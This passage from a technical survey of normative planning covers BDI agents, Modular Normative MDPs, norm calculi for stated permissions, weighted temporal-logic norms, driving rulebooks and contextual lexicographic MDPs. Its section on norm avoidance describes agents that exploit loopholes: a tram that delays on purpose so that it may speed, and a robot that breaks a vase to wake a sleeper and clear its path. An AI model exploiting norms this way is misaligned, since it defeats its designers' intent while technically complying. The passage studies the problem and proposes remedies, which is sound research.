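At every step, the planner considers each subset of the relevant norms that it could obey. Ten relevant norms have 1,024 subsets, and the number multiplies with each step, so the search takes exponential time in the worst case. Oren and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated grid with bombs and ten rules. The agent gained 10 points for blowing up a bomb, lost 100 if a bomb exploded too close to it, and lost 1 for stepping onto a dangerous bomb's square. An agent that always obeyed the norms stayed still forever when dangerous bombs surrounded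 it. The agent that could break norms stepped onto one of the squares, losing 1 point, and blew up the bomb on the opposite side from a safe distance. The two agents behaved differently only when surrounded, so the gain across random grids was small. Both took about 13 seconds to choose each action on a 2.4 GHz computer, which is slow for such a small grid.

### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

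Many agents choose from prewritten plans instead of searching for new ones. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has beliefs about the world, goals (its desires) and a library of plans that a programmer has written for those goals. Its intentions are the plans it has committed to. When a goal comes up, the agent picks a plan whose conditions hold and starts on it, working out the details of later steps when it reaches them. This saves time, but the programmer who wrote a plan for getting to work, for example, may not have thought of the norm that passengers need a ticket.

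Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues compared seven earlier approaches in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (2026), checking whether each could add steps to a plan to comply with a norm, violate a norm knowingly, and choose a different plan because of a norm. By their count, five could violate a norm knowingly and four let norms affect the choice of plan, but none could add steps. Only one ran on standard BDI software without modification. Their own system does all of this, but they also chose the criteria.

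Each norm becomes a goal with its own small set of plans. For the ticket norm, the agent can ride without a ticket and risk a fine, buy a ticket, or do nothing if the norm does not apply to it. The programmer then links the plan for taking the train to this new goal, at a point where the agent can still buy a ticket. The link acts partly as an activation condition, because the agent considers the norm only when it reaches that point in the plan.

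The agent compares the rough costs of its options. In the example, a ticket costs 1 and the expected fine counts as 1.5. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how much it values paying for public services. A factor of 0.5 lowers the ticket's weighted cost to 0.5, so the agent buys it, while a factor of 2 raises it to 2, so the agent rides without one. If driving is cheaper than both, the agent drives.

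The programmer can change who the norm applies to with one line of code, for example by redefining "passenger" to exempt children under five. Prohibitions on states are harder to handle because standard BDI software does not look ahead. To obey "do not be on the train without a ticket", the agent must foresee that boarding will put it in the forbidden state. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action instead, as in "do not board without a ticket", which often works but is not equivalent. Their system also cannot adopt new norms while it runs, and they have demonstrated it only on worked examples.

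### The Modular Normative MDP

Krishnamoorthy, Katia Sycara and colleagues developed the Modular Normative MDP in 2018 and 2019. It replaces one full model with many small ones and keeps the norms out of the states, whose number would otherwise double with each added norm.

The designer begins with an MDP for a task, such as carrying a parcel to the study. The MDP gives each move its ordinary reward and includes no norms.

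Next, the program goes through the possible sets of norms and keeps those that can be active together. For each such set, it first uses the norms' priorities to drop any norm that loses a conflict. Then it copies the task MDP and changes only the rewards:

R_i(s, a, s′) = R_0(s, a, s′) + B_i(s, a, s′)

Here R_0 is the task's reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in *s′*, and B_i is the penalty, a negative number, for violating the norms in set *i*. The program solves these MDPs in advance and stores the optimal policy for each.

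At run time, the robot checks which norms are active in its current state, looks up the policy for that set of norms and takes the action that policy gives. A decision tree over features of the context can supply the list of active norms. After each move, the robot checks again and may switch to another policy. When the owner adds a norm, the program has to solve only the models for sets that include it.

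Switching policies can trap the robot in a loop between the hall and the landing. Suppose it can reach the study through the bedroom or the kitchen, and each move costs 1. From the hall, the bedroom route takes 2 moves, and the kitchen route takes 3 because the robot has to cross the landing first. From the landing, the kitchen route takes 2 moves, and the bedroom route takes 3 because the robot has to go back through the hall. One norm protects a sleeper in the bedroom, with a penalty of 4, and is active only when the robot is in the hall. Another protects the wet kitchen floor, with a penalty of 6, and is active only when the robot is on the landing.

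| Position | Norms in the policy | Cost by bedroom | Cost by kitchen | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Bedroom only | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 | To the landing |
| Landing | Kitchen only | 3 | 2 + 6 = 8 | To the hall |
| Hall | Both | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 6 = 9 | Into the bedroom |
| Landing | Both | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 + 6 = 8 | To the hall |

With separate policies, the robot walks back and forth between the hall and the landing forever, because on each side it ignores the penalty on the other. In Krishnamoorthy's solution, the robot watches for repeated state-action pairs and, when it detects a loop, switches to the policy for all the norms involved. In the example, that policy takes it through the bedroom, which is the violation with the lower penalty.

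The thesis describes this combined policy as already computed by the program. However, its algorithm builds models only for norms that apply together in at least one state, and these two never do. A designer would have to add the combined model to the library or let the robot solve it when the loop occurs.

The saving depends on how many norms can be active at once. With ten norms, of which at most two can be active together, the method uses 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 models, each the size of the task MDP. The single full model is 2^10 = 1,024 times that size. If all ten norms can be active together, the method uses 1,024 small models and saves nothing. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the method turns into the full model when all the norms interact.

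He tested the method in 2019 on MDPs with random transitions, rewards and norms. The full model's running time grew exponentially with the total number of norms, while the modular method's grew exponentially only with the number that interact. The modular policy earned slightly less reward than the full one. Random norms keep the designer from picking convenient cases, but the test reveals little about how many norms are active together in a real home, which determines whether the method is fast enough. In a separate traffic simulation, a car obeyed lane directions, speed limits and a stop sign until a hospital emergency activated a higher-priority norm, and then it ignored the others.

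The reward is lost partly because the planner treats norms as fixed. Each small model includes the penalties for the norms that are active now and cannot represent a change in them. Suppose the penalty for disturbing the sleeper is 5, and the robot in the hall can reach the study by crossing the bedroom, which takes 2 moves, or by a garden path, which takes 6 moves and has a gate that locks behind it. The sleeper's alarm clock is about to ring, after which the bedroom will be empty. Waiting one move and then crossing the bedroom would take 3 moves and incur no penalty. But the policy for the bedroom norm has no state in which the sleeper has left, so it scores the bedroom route at 7 (2 moves plus the penalty) and the garden route at 6, and the robot goes out through the gate. The planner can also make the opposite error, such as starting a long, noisy job a minute before quiet hours begin.

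### A separate planning mode for obligations

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* describes simulated agents that collect apples beside a river. They also switch between simpler problems, but treat prohibitions and obligations differently. Most of the time they plan for reward and include a penalty for breaking prohibitions, such as the ban on taking apples from someone else's territory. They leave obligations out of this calculation.

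An obligation in this system has a trigger, a state to bring about and a time limit. For example, a cleaner agent must clean the river within 20 steps if more than 30% of it is polluted. When the trigger occurs, the agent switches to a second mode and looks for the lowest-cost way to bring about the required state. It still counts the costs of its actions and of breaking prohibitions, but its only reward is 1 for fulfilling the obligation, so it gets nothing for collecting an apple on the way. Afterwards it takes the next obligation in its queue or goes back to planning for reward.

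This division keeps both problems small, but a cleaner planning for reward does not prepare for the obligation. When pollution is at 29%, the cleaner may set off for a distant orchard and then have to turn round a few steps later, or be unable to get back within 20 steps.

These agents also have to decide which norms exist, since they only assign a probability to each possible norm. They can obey every norm whose probability is above a threshold, or they can draw a set of norms at random according to those probabilities, obey it for a while, and then draw again. Thresholds are steadier, so they suit norms with serious consequences when broken, while random draws make the agents try out norms they are unsure of.

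### Norms that people state and revise in conversation

The planners described so far receive their norms from a designer or infer them from behaviour. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2025), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms*, start from norms that people state. In their example, a woman named Karli tells an AI agent, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she allows the agent to tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. After she has children, she tells it to share her health conditions with them. She never restates all her instructions, so the agent has to work out which norms currently hold.

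The agent stores each statement as a record with a context, a behaviour and a verdict (obligatory, optional or impermissible). The context for the permission about prescriptions is that the listener is Karli's husband. If they divorced and the agent knew it, the permission would lapse without Karli having to withdraw it.

For sensitive matters such as health data, the agent assumes that anything Karli has not permitted is forbidden. It also treats obligations as permissions, so "you must share" merely allows the agent to share when someone asks. When a permission and a prohibition are both active, the outcome depends on which behaviours they cover and sometimes on which came later.

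| What the prohibition covers | Which norm prevails |
|---|---|
| Everything the permission covers, or more | The later one |
| Only part of what the permission covers | The prohibition, for that part, in either order |
| Some of the same behaviour and some other behaviour | The prohibition, where they overlap, in either order |

Olson and colleagues work through a case in which Karli has said, "You may share my medical records," and also, "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking." When her daughter asks about Karli's health records, the agent can prove that answering is a way of sharing Karli's medical records, which is permitted. No prohibition applies, so the agent answers. When her husband asks whether she is taking a particular medicine, answering would again be a way of sharing her medical records, but it would also be a way of telling him her prescriptions, which she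 has forbidden. The prohibition covers only part of what the permission covers, so it prevails for that part, and the agent does not tell him.

These rules differ from the principle that the more specific norm wins, which settled the asparagus case. Suppose Karli first says, "You must share my health conditions with my children," and later, "Do not share my medical records." Under that principle, the children would keep their access as an exception to the ban. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, the fuller 2026 version of the work, the later, broader ban cancels the earlier instruction completely. Karli may have wanted to start afresh, or she may have forgotten that she had made an exception. Refusing to share is the safer mistake if the only danger is a leak, but here it also breaks an obligation. The calculus does not count this as a violation because it has turned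 the obligation into a permission.

The agent applies the calculus inside a hierarchical task network, a kind of planner that breaks a task into smaller tasks using methods with preconditions. The method for answering a question has the usual preconditions, such as the agent knowing the answer, and also requires a proof that the answer is permissible to the person it concerns. If the proof fails, the agent replies, "Sorry I can't say."

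A failed proof blocks the action, but an agent that lacks knowledge can still do something prohibited. Suppose the agent knows that the medicine is in Karli's medical records but does not know that it is a prescription. It can prove that the permission covers the husband's question but not that the prohibition does, so it answers him. The formal proofs in the 2026 paper assume that the agent has the background knowledge it needs.

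The same paper tests a chatbot called SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic conversations about less delicate matters, such as food and drink. In one, a user named Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He tells the bot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the bot should refuse, because the two statements overlap and the prohibition prevails. SocialBot gave the expected answer in every conversation. Because the researchers supplied the expected answers themselves, this result shows that the program follows the rules and interprets the test sentences correctly, but not that a real user would want this answer about juice. He might well have meant juice as an exception for Socrates. The system also considers only one person's norms at a time, so it cannot handle a request on which Karli and her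 husband disagree.

### Norm avoidance

A planner that knows what switches a norm off can use this knowledge to escape it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners could go out for walks, which defeated the purpose of the rules without breaking them. An earlier experiment with a "vegan" version of Pac-Man has the same kind of loophole. The norm forbids the agent to eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost beside it in self-defence. Because eating ghosts earns points, the agent gains by walking up to orange ghosts.

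The earthquake planner has the same weakness when it leaves the water untested, and a full MDP that included the sleeper in the bedroom would have it too. If knocking over a vase takes one move and makes the sleeper get up and leave, the robot can then cross the bedroom for a total cost of 3, compared with 6 for the garden path. Unless noise has its own penalty, the optimal policy is to break the vase. The Modular Normative MDP's policies cannot represent the norm going out of force, so its robot would neither wake the sleeper to clear the way nor wait for the alarm clock.

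A designer cannot simply forbid the agent to change whether a norm applies, because putting out the fire, which is the purpose of the fire norm, also takes that norm out of force. The thesis therefore looks at what the agent does after a norm has stopped applying. It distinguishes violation (breaking a norm that applies) from non-compliance (doing what the norm would forbid while an exception suspends it). Non-compliance is suspect if the agent caused the exception, unless it did so while pursuing a legitimate goal that it could not have reached otherwise. Even when the exception has an outside cause, the agent should take a fully compliant route to its goal if one exists.

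To apply this, the agent needs a test of responsibility. In the thesis, an agent is responsible for suspending a norm if another available action would have made the suspension less likely. The agent learns from experience which actions make a suspension less likely, in the same way that it learns how much reward to expect from each.

Suppose a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. An agent that maximises reward waits at the stop to pick up extra passengers, falls behind and then speeds, all without committing a violation. The simplest remedy, called Lex, ranks the agent's objectives lexicographically. The agent first minimises violations, then minimises non-compliance with norms it suspended itself, and only then maximises reward. Leaving on time and waiting in order to speed involve equally many violations, but waiting also leads to non-compliance with a speed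 limit that the agent suspended by making the tram late. The agent therefore leaves on time.

Lex fails when someone else causes the exception. Suppose a car may drive on the pavement only if the road is blocked. An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a longer detour. The car is not responsible for the obstacle, so Lex lets it take the pavement. A second version, Lex-C, also maximises the number of goals reached and then minimises all non-compliance before it considers reward. With Lex-C, the car takes the detour and still reaches its destination.

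The third version, Lex-O, allows a suspension that the agent caused while pursuing a legitimate goal. In the thesis's example, a household may buy power from the national grid only if it has used less than its best share of a common pool. The household gives some of its share to its neighbours, which also makes the exception apply. Under Lex and Lex-C, it shares the energy but then doesn't buy any, whereas under Lex-O it may do both.

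The thesis tests the methods on six small cases in which each action has only one possible outcome. Maximising reward gives the intended behaviour in one case, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. Which behaviour counts as intended is a judgement made in the thesis, which notes that someone who disagrees with that judgement in the household case should prefer Lex-C.

Whether the tram may wait depends on which of its aims the designer treats as goals and which as rewards. In the first tram case, extra passengers only add to the reward, so the tram must leave on time. In another case, the physical situation is almost the same, but the stop is busy and serving its passengers is a goal. The tram may then wait, though it should make up the time by shortening its next stop instead of speeding. The methods also apply to only one agent at a time. If two agents suspended each other's norms,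 each could point to an outside cause, and the thesis leaves that case open.

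## Planners that rank norms by context

In the kitchen, the norm about the fire and the norm about the child can both be in force, and the right order depends on how close the child is to the flames. Suppose, for illustration, that putting out the fire takes two steps and leading the child out takes one. The child has to leave even after the fire is out, because the room is full of smoke. The penalty is 5 for each step the fire burns and *w* for each step the child is in the room.

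| Order | Cost of the burning fire | Cost of the child's presence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire first | 2 × 5 = 10 | 3*w* | 10 + 3*w* |
| Child first | 3 × 5 = 15 | *w* | 15 + *w* |

The totals are equal when *w* is 2.5. The robot leads the child out first if *w* is higher and fights the fire first if it is lower. No single value gives both of the orders we want, so a fixed weight fails just as a fixed ranking did in the first section. Setting *w* to 0 for a child at the window has the same effect as deactivating the norm, so the robot would have no reason to lead the child out of the smoke afterwards.

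A weight that depends on context solves the problem. If *w* is 8 near the stove, putting the child first has a penalty of 23, compared with 34 for putting the fire first. If *w* is 1 at the window, putting the fire first has the lower penalty, 13 rather than 16.

Weights can also handle two children, as long as each norm instance has its own. Moving the near child, putting out the fire and then moving the far child gives a total penalty of 8 + 15 + 4 = 27, while moving both children before putting out the fire gives at least 30. The order with the lowest penalty always takes tasks from highest to lowest weight per step of work, which is 8 for the near child, 5/2 = 2.5 for the fire and 1 for the far child. The order of a child and the fire therefore switches when the child's weight per step crosses 2.5.

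### Weighted norms in temporal logic

Kasenberg and Scheutz built a planner that adds up penalties of this kind for settings where actions can fail and norms concern a whole course of events. Each norm consists of a weight and a formula in linear temporal logic. At every step, the agent either keeps or suspends each norm, and suspending a norm for one step adds a penalty equal to its weight. The planner multiplies a penalty *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, where γ is a discount factor of 0.99, and minimises the expected total.

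To check a formula such as "the floor stays dry until the guests leave", the planner needs some memory of what has happened. It translates each formula into an automaton, a machine that changes state as the facts change and so tracks what the norm still requires. When the agent suspends a norm, the norm's automaton keeps its current state, as if the step had not happened.

The planner then builds a product MDP. Each state combines a world state with a state of every automaton, and each action combines a physical action with a choice to keep or suspend each norm. The planner finds groups of states in which the agent can remain forever while satisfying all the formulas, not counting the suspended steps. It then computes the lowest-penalty policy for reaching such a group and staying there.

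Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in a two-room home. A person wanders between the rooms and makes messes. The robot has up to four norms.

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

When cleaning is the only norm, the robot can't comply fully because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot occasionally suspends the norm to recharge, since a flat battery would mean suspending it forever.

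In another scenario, a puddle would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, compared with 200 for the damage, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room, the robot cleans it up in the meantime.

Broken glass is harder because vacuuming it up damages the robot, but leaving it injures the person if they walk in, which happens with probability 0.125 at each step. Ignoring the glass for a single step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The robot therefore vacuums it up, since the damage carries a penalty of only 200.

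In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person about the glass, but the person may be on the phone. Going over to warn them has an expected cost of 3.96, because there is a 0.8 chance the call is still going on. Leaving the glass on the floor forever costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

The last result depends heavily on the discount factor, which sets how much weight the planner gives to later violations. With γ = 0.999, leaving the glass forever would carry a total penalty of 1,000, and the robot would vacuum it up instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether later violations should count for less. They note that minimising the average penalty per step would ignore temporary violations altogether.

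The weights stay the same in all four scenarios, yet the robot vacuums up the glass in one and leaves it in another. Fixed weights can therefore produce behaviour that depends on context if the relevant differences affect the penalties. In the kitchen, the child's position does not affect the penalty, because this planner penalises each step equally whether the child is at the window or beside the flames. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes this as typical of planners that rank temporal-logic requirements, which measure violations by how long they last.

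Splitting the child norm by distance, as suggested earlier, would solve this, but it adds norms, and the planner's time and memory grow exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms give 16 keep-or-suspend combinations for every physical action, and 20 norms give more than a million. The Modular Normative MDP in the previous section avoids some of this growth when few norms are active together. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest using heuristics to pick out the norms likely to be relevant, but leave this to future work.

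### A fixed order of values

The weights in the vacuum-cleaning example are far apart, so they work almost like a ranking. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) uses an actual ranking. Its agent has a ranked list of value levels, each a set of temporal-logic formulas. Some values are ethical, such as not harming people, and others are merely good practice, such as not leaving doors open. The paper defines a moral conflict as a situation in which no plan satisfies every value.

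Without priority levels, the agent could only look for plans that give up as little as possible. Suppose it must either kill someone or leave a door open. Each option violates one value and satisfies the other, so the two would count as equally good. With levels, the agent compares plans lexicographically, starting with the most important values, so it leaves the door open.

Grandi and colleagues define two ways to compare plans within a level. The quantitative version ranks the plan that satisfies more values higher. The qualitative version ranks a plan higher only if it satisfies everything the other plan satisfies and something more. If one plan keeps a promise and another spares two people some inconvenience, the quantitative version ranks the second higher, while the qualitative version leaves the two unranked.

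The list also ranks the agent's own goals, and Grandi and colleagues call their position the agent's degree of morality. An agent with the lowest degree ranks its goals above all its values, and one with the highest degree ranks them below all its values. Grandi and colleagues recommend restricting this setting in practice so that a robot's goals cannot override its safety values.

They also separate conflicts that depend on the starting situation from those that arise in every starting situation, given what the robot can do. A designer could look for the second type before deploying the robot.

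A plan in this system either satisfies a value or does not. "Eventually the fire is out" and "eventually the child is safe" are both satisfied whichever the robot does first, so the kitchen plans tie. Deadlines would break the tie, because the robot could satisfy only one of "the fire is out within two steps" and "the child is out within one step". But the order of levels is fixed, so the robot would make the same choice wherever the child is standing, unless the designer writes the child's position into the values.

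### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a more flexible ranking for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, where 0 means full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess speed. For collisions with people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. A rulebook can rank one rule above another, rank the two equally, or leave them unranked relative to each other.

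Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. If the ranking is complete and has no ties, this ordering is lexicographic.

An example from Censi and colleagues has an obstacle blocking part of the lane. The top rule is not to get stuck. Below it are two rules that are unranked against each other, to keep clear of the obstacle and to stay in the lane. The lowest rule is to keep the path short. Three of the car's options are these:

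| Option | Gets stuck | Passes too close | Leaves the lane | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 1 | 0 | Middle |
| Swing out | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longest |

Squeezing past is better than stopping because it does better on the top rule, which is against getting stuck, and worse only on path length. Swinging out is also better than stopping, because the same rule outweighs leaving the lane and taking a longer path. But squeezing past and swinging out cannot be ranked against each other, because they tie on the top rule and each does worse than the other on one of the two middle rules.

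A manufacturer or regulator can settle the matter by ranking the middle rules. In planning experiments by Censi and colleagues, the car stayed in its lane and passed close to a parked vehicle when lane keeping ranked first, but crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked first. Adding such a ranking never reverses a preference already in the rulebook, and neither does adding a new rule below all the others. A local authority can therefore build on a shared rulebook, as a later section describes.

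In 2019 nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the road rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, in about a dozen priority groups. The rarer rules include "do not scare farm animals".

The order of rules in a rulebook does not change with the situation, but their violation scores do. For example, a rule about pedestrians has a score of 0 on an empty road. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) adds activation, so the car considers only rules about things its sensors have detected. Each detected pedestrian or parked car is a separate instance with its own violation score, and the planner combines these scores into a total for the rule. All instances of a rule share its priority, so the car cannot rank one pedestrian above another.

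Xiao and colleagues require every pair of rules to be either ranked or equal in importance. Their planner first looks for a way to obey every rule. If there is none, it relaxes groups of rules, starting with the least important, until it finds a drivable path. The number of combinations to try can double with each added group.

Xiao and colleagues also use the method to grade driving. A trajectory fails if the program can find another that violates the rules less, even if the alternative is only slightly better. They suggest adding a "provisional pass" for such close cases.

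### Ranking plans when outcomes are uncertain

The comparison of the three driving options assumes that the planner knows how each one turns out. In practice a car has to choose before it knows whether a pedestrian will step into the road. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule a measure of risk and a threshold. The new score is the amount by which the risk exceeds the threshold:

score = max(risk − threshold, 0)

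The risk can be the average violation, the worst possible violation, the value at risk or the conditional value at risk. At level 0.99, the value at risk is the smallest score that the violation has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding, and the conditional value at risk is roughly the average violation over the worst 1% of cases. Different rules can use different measures.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches people on a pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding collisions is the top rule, followed by lane keeping. Traffic flow and passenger comfort rank below both, with no order between them. The collision score is the square of the speed at impact.

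| Manoeuvre | Chance of a collision | Collision score if one happens | Average collision score | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow down gently | 0.01 | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow, 1.77 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | None | 0 | Traffic flow, 15; comfort, 12.25 |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0 | None | 0 | Lane keeping, 1 |

Slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. The model can represent this because the pedestrians' behaviour depends on what the car does.

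The best manoeuvre depends on the measure and the threshold. If the designer accepts a collision probability of up to 0.001, the car keeps going, because that violates no other rule. If the designer demands a lower probability, the car brakes to a stop or moves over, depending on whether the lane rule tolerates a deviation of 1 metre. If the designer looks at the worst case and accepts collision scores of up to 200, slowing down gently can be best, but this in effect means accepting collisions at about 14 metres per second, a speed at which many pedestrians would die.

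An earlier objection to lexicographic orderings was that a one-in-a-million difference in the top norm would settle every choice. Thresholds address this objection because such differences don't count below the threshold.

They can also give both intended orders in the kitchen under one fixed ranking, because the context changes only the scores. For example, the child rule can rank above the fire rule and have a threshold of 5, with the child's danger scored as 8 per step near the stove and 1 per step at the window. When the child is at the window, the danger totals 3 if the robot deals with the fire first and 1 if it deals with the child first. Both totals are below the threshold, so the fire rule determines the order and the robot fights the fire first. When the child is near the stove, the totals are 24 and 8. Both exceed the threshold, but 8 exceeds it by less, so the robot moves the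 child first.

The drawback is that the planner ignores all differences below the threshold. Two plans with danger totals of 0.1 and 4.9 tie on the child rule, even if the safer one is no worse in any other way. A designer could fix this by adding a second copy of the rule, without a threshold, at the bottom of the rulebook to break such ties.

A follow-up paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), gives an algorithm for finding the best policy under these scores. The algorithm goes through the rules from highest to lowest priority. If some of the remaining policies keep a rule's risk below its threshold, it keeps all of them and discards the rest. If none does, it keeps those with the lowest risk. Finding these sets exactly would usually take too long, so the algorithm divides the space of policies into boxes and calculates limits on the risk within each box.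 It can stop at any time and report how far its answer might be from the best at each priority level. This requires knowing in advance how quickly the risk can change between similar policies, which a designer may not know.

### A different order for each context

All the rankings so far are fixed. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) presents the Contextual Lexicographic Markov Decision Process (CLMDP), a model in which the ranking can change as the agent moves around. The model ranks objectives, such as delivering a parcel quickly or not getting in people's way, and some of these objectives express norms. Each context has its own lexicographic order of objectives and its own reward functions. When a state fits several contexts, a separate ranking of the contexts determines which one applies.

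One of their test problems is a delivery robot in a warehouse. Its contexts, from highest to lowest rank, are as follows.

| Context | Where it applies | Order of objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Caution zone | Slippery tiles | Avoid slip damage, deliver quickly, avoid inconveniencing workers |
| Normal operation | Everywhere else | Deliver quickly, avoid slip damage, avoid inconveniencing workers |
| Worker zone | Narrow corridors with workers | Avoid inconveniencing workers, deliver quickly, avoid slip damage |

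A slippery corridor with workers in it counts as a caution zone, so the workers' convenience comes last there. The robot uses one context's order and does not combine the orders of two contexts. If the designer thinks the workers' convenience should come second in such a corridor, the model needs a fourth context. With many overlapping features, the number of contexts can grow as quickly as the number of narrow norms did in the section on logic.

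The planner computes a policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere. It then merges them by taking each state's action from the policy for that state's context. This can create loops like the one between the hall and the landing in the previous section.

To detect loops, the planner gives the goal a value of 1 and passes this value back, discounted, through the states that lead to it under the merged policy. If a state's value is still 0 at the end, the robot can never reach the goal from that state, which Rustagi and colleagues call a conflict.

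The repair starts with the lowest-ranked context involved in the conflict. The planner keeps the actions in all higher-ranked contexts unchanged, computes new policies for this context and any below it, and checks again. If the conflict remains, it includes the next context up and repeats the process, recomputing the policies for every context if necessary. Rustagi and colleagues argue that this finds a policy without conflicts whenever one exists.

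In the hall-and-landing example, the result depends on which context ranks higher. Suppose every objective also includes a small penalty for each step. If the hall ranks higher, the planner keeps the robot's move from the hall to the landing and recomputes its action on the landing, so the robot crosses the wet kitchen floor. If the landing ranks higher, the planner keeps the move from the landing back to the hall, so the robot goes through the bedroom and disturbs the sleeper. Krishnamoorthy's method chose the smaller of the two penalties, whereas this repair never compares them.

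Whether the repair works depends on how the designer writes the rewards, which must include the penalty for each step. Without that penalty, a robot that walks back and forth forever fully satisfies the objective of staying off the wet floor. If that objective ranks highest on the landing, recomputing the policy will produce the same loop.

Rustagi and colleagues simulated the warehouse, an underwater robot that collects samples among corals, and a semi-autonomous taxi. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent reached its goal, averaged over 100 trials in five versions of each problem. The first row is for an adaptation of an older lexicographic planner. The second is for a neural network that Yang and colleagues developed in 2019, which takes the state and a set of weights as input.

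| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older lexicographic planner | 39.2 | 28.3 | 88.7 |
| Neural network with weights | 62.4 | 94.1 | 98.6 |
| CLMDP without repair | 88.4 | 83 | 95.2 |
| CLMDP with repair | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CLMDP with repair and learned contexts | 97.2 | 96.4 | 62.8 |

The repair removed all conflicts from the merged policy. Without it, the policy had conflicts in 34.2% of cases in the warehouse problem and 19.8% in the underwater problem.

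Rustagi and colleagues also compared the methods by their scores on their worst objective, and the CLMDP with known contexts scored highest. This is a strange standard for a lexicographic planner, which is supposed to sacrifice low-ranked objectives when necessary. A high worst score shows that the planner balances its objectives well in these problems, but not that it respects the intended order.

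They then tried the warehouse task on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with five trials for each method. On a scale where 1 is best, the CLMDP with repair scored 0.90 for avoiding slip damage and 0.93 for not inconveniencing workers. The older lexicographic planner scored 0.72 and 0.94, and the neural network 0.43 and 0.83. Without the repair, the robot did not reach the goal and scored 0 on both. The method can therefore run on a real robot, but five trials in one room are little evidence of how it would perform in a busy warehouse.

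### Working out which context applies

The last row of the simulation table shows what happens when the planner does not know which context governs each state. It infers this from ten demonstrations by a simulated expert in each version of a problem. The probability of context *c* in state *s*, given the observed rewards *r* and the demonstrations *τ*, is

P(*c* | *s*, *r*, *τ*) ∝ Σ_*a* P(*r* | *s*, *a*, *c*) × P(*a* | *s*, *c*, *τ*) × P(*c* | *τ*)

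where the sum runs over the actions *a*. The first factor is 1 if the rewards match those of context *c* and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the expert took action *a* and the policy for *c* would have done the same, and 0 otherwise. The third is the probability of *c* before considering the state in detail.

If an expert in the kitchen leads the child out even though the fire is burning, the planner assigns that state to the context "child near the fire", because that context's policy recommends the action and the policy for "child far away" does not. If both policies recommended the same action, the demonstration would not help identify the context. For states without demonstrations, the planner uses only the rewards and each context's policy, and it breaks ties in favour of the higher-ranked context.

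With inferred contexts, the taxi reached its goal in only 62.8% of runs, and the results varied widely between runs. The merged policy had no conflicts, but the conflict check only rules out states from which the goal can never be reached, so a policy that usually fails can still pass. Rustagi and colleagues blame wrongly assigned contexts and expect more demonstrations to help.

The method learns where each context applies, but it needs the order of objectives within each context, the rewards and the ranking of contexts as inputs. Rustagi and colleagues note that choosing these inputs raises ethical questions beyond the technical problem.

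They define contexts by exogenous features, which the agent's actions do not affect. A delivery robot cannot dry a slippery tile, although it can go round it. In the experiments, the context also depends on whether the underwater robot is carrying a sample. In the kitchen, by contrast, the context is the child's distance from the fire, and the robot changes this by leading the child away. Once the child is far enough away, the order of the norms reverses and the robot turns back to the fire, perhaps with the child still in the smoke. The planner computes each context's policy as if that context's order will last, so it does not account for the reversal.

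If an agent could foresee changes of context, the problem of norm avoidance from the previous section would return, since the agent could change the context to get a more convenient ranking. Keeping contexts outside the agent's influence avoids this problem, but it also excludes many situations in which a household robot would need to reorder its norms.

### Weights compared with lexicographic orders

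Weights can reproduce any ranking of norms that an agent either obeys or breaks. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) reward a car for each rule it satisfies, and the reward grows exponentially with the rule's rank. With three rules and a base of 2.01, the rewards are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. Satisfying the top rule earns more than satisfying both others, so the car never breaks the top rule to satisfy them.

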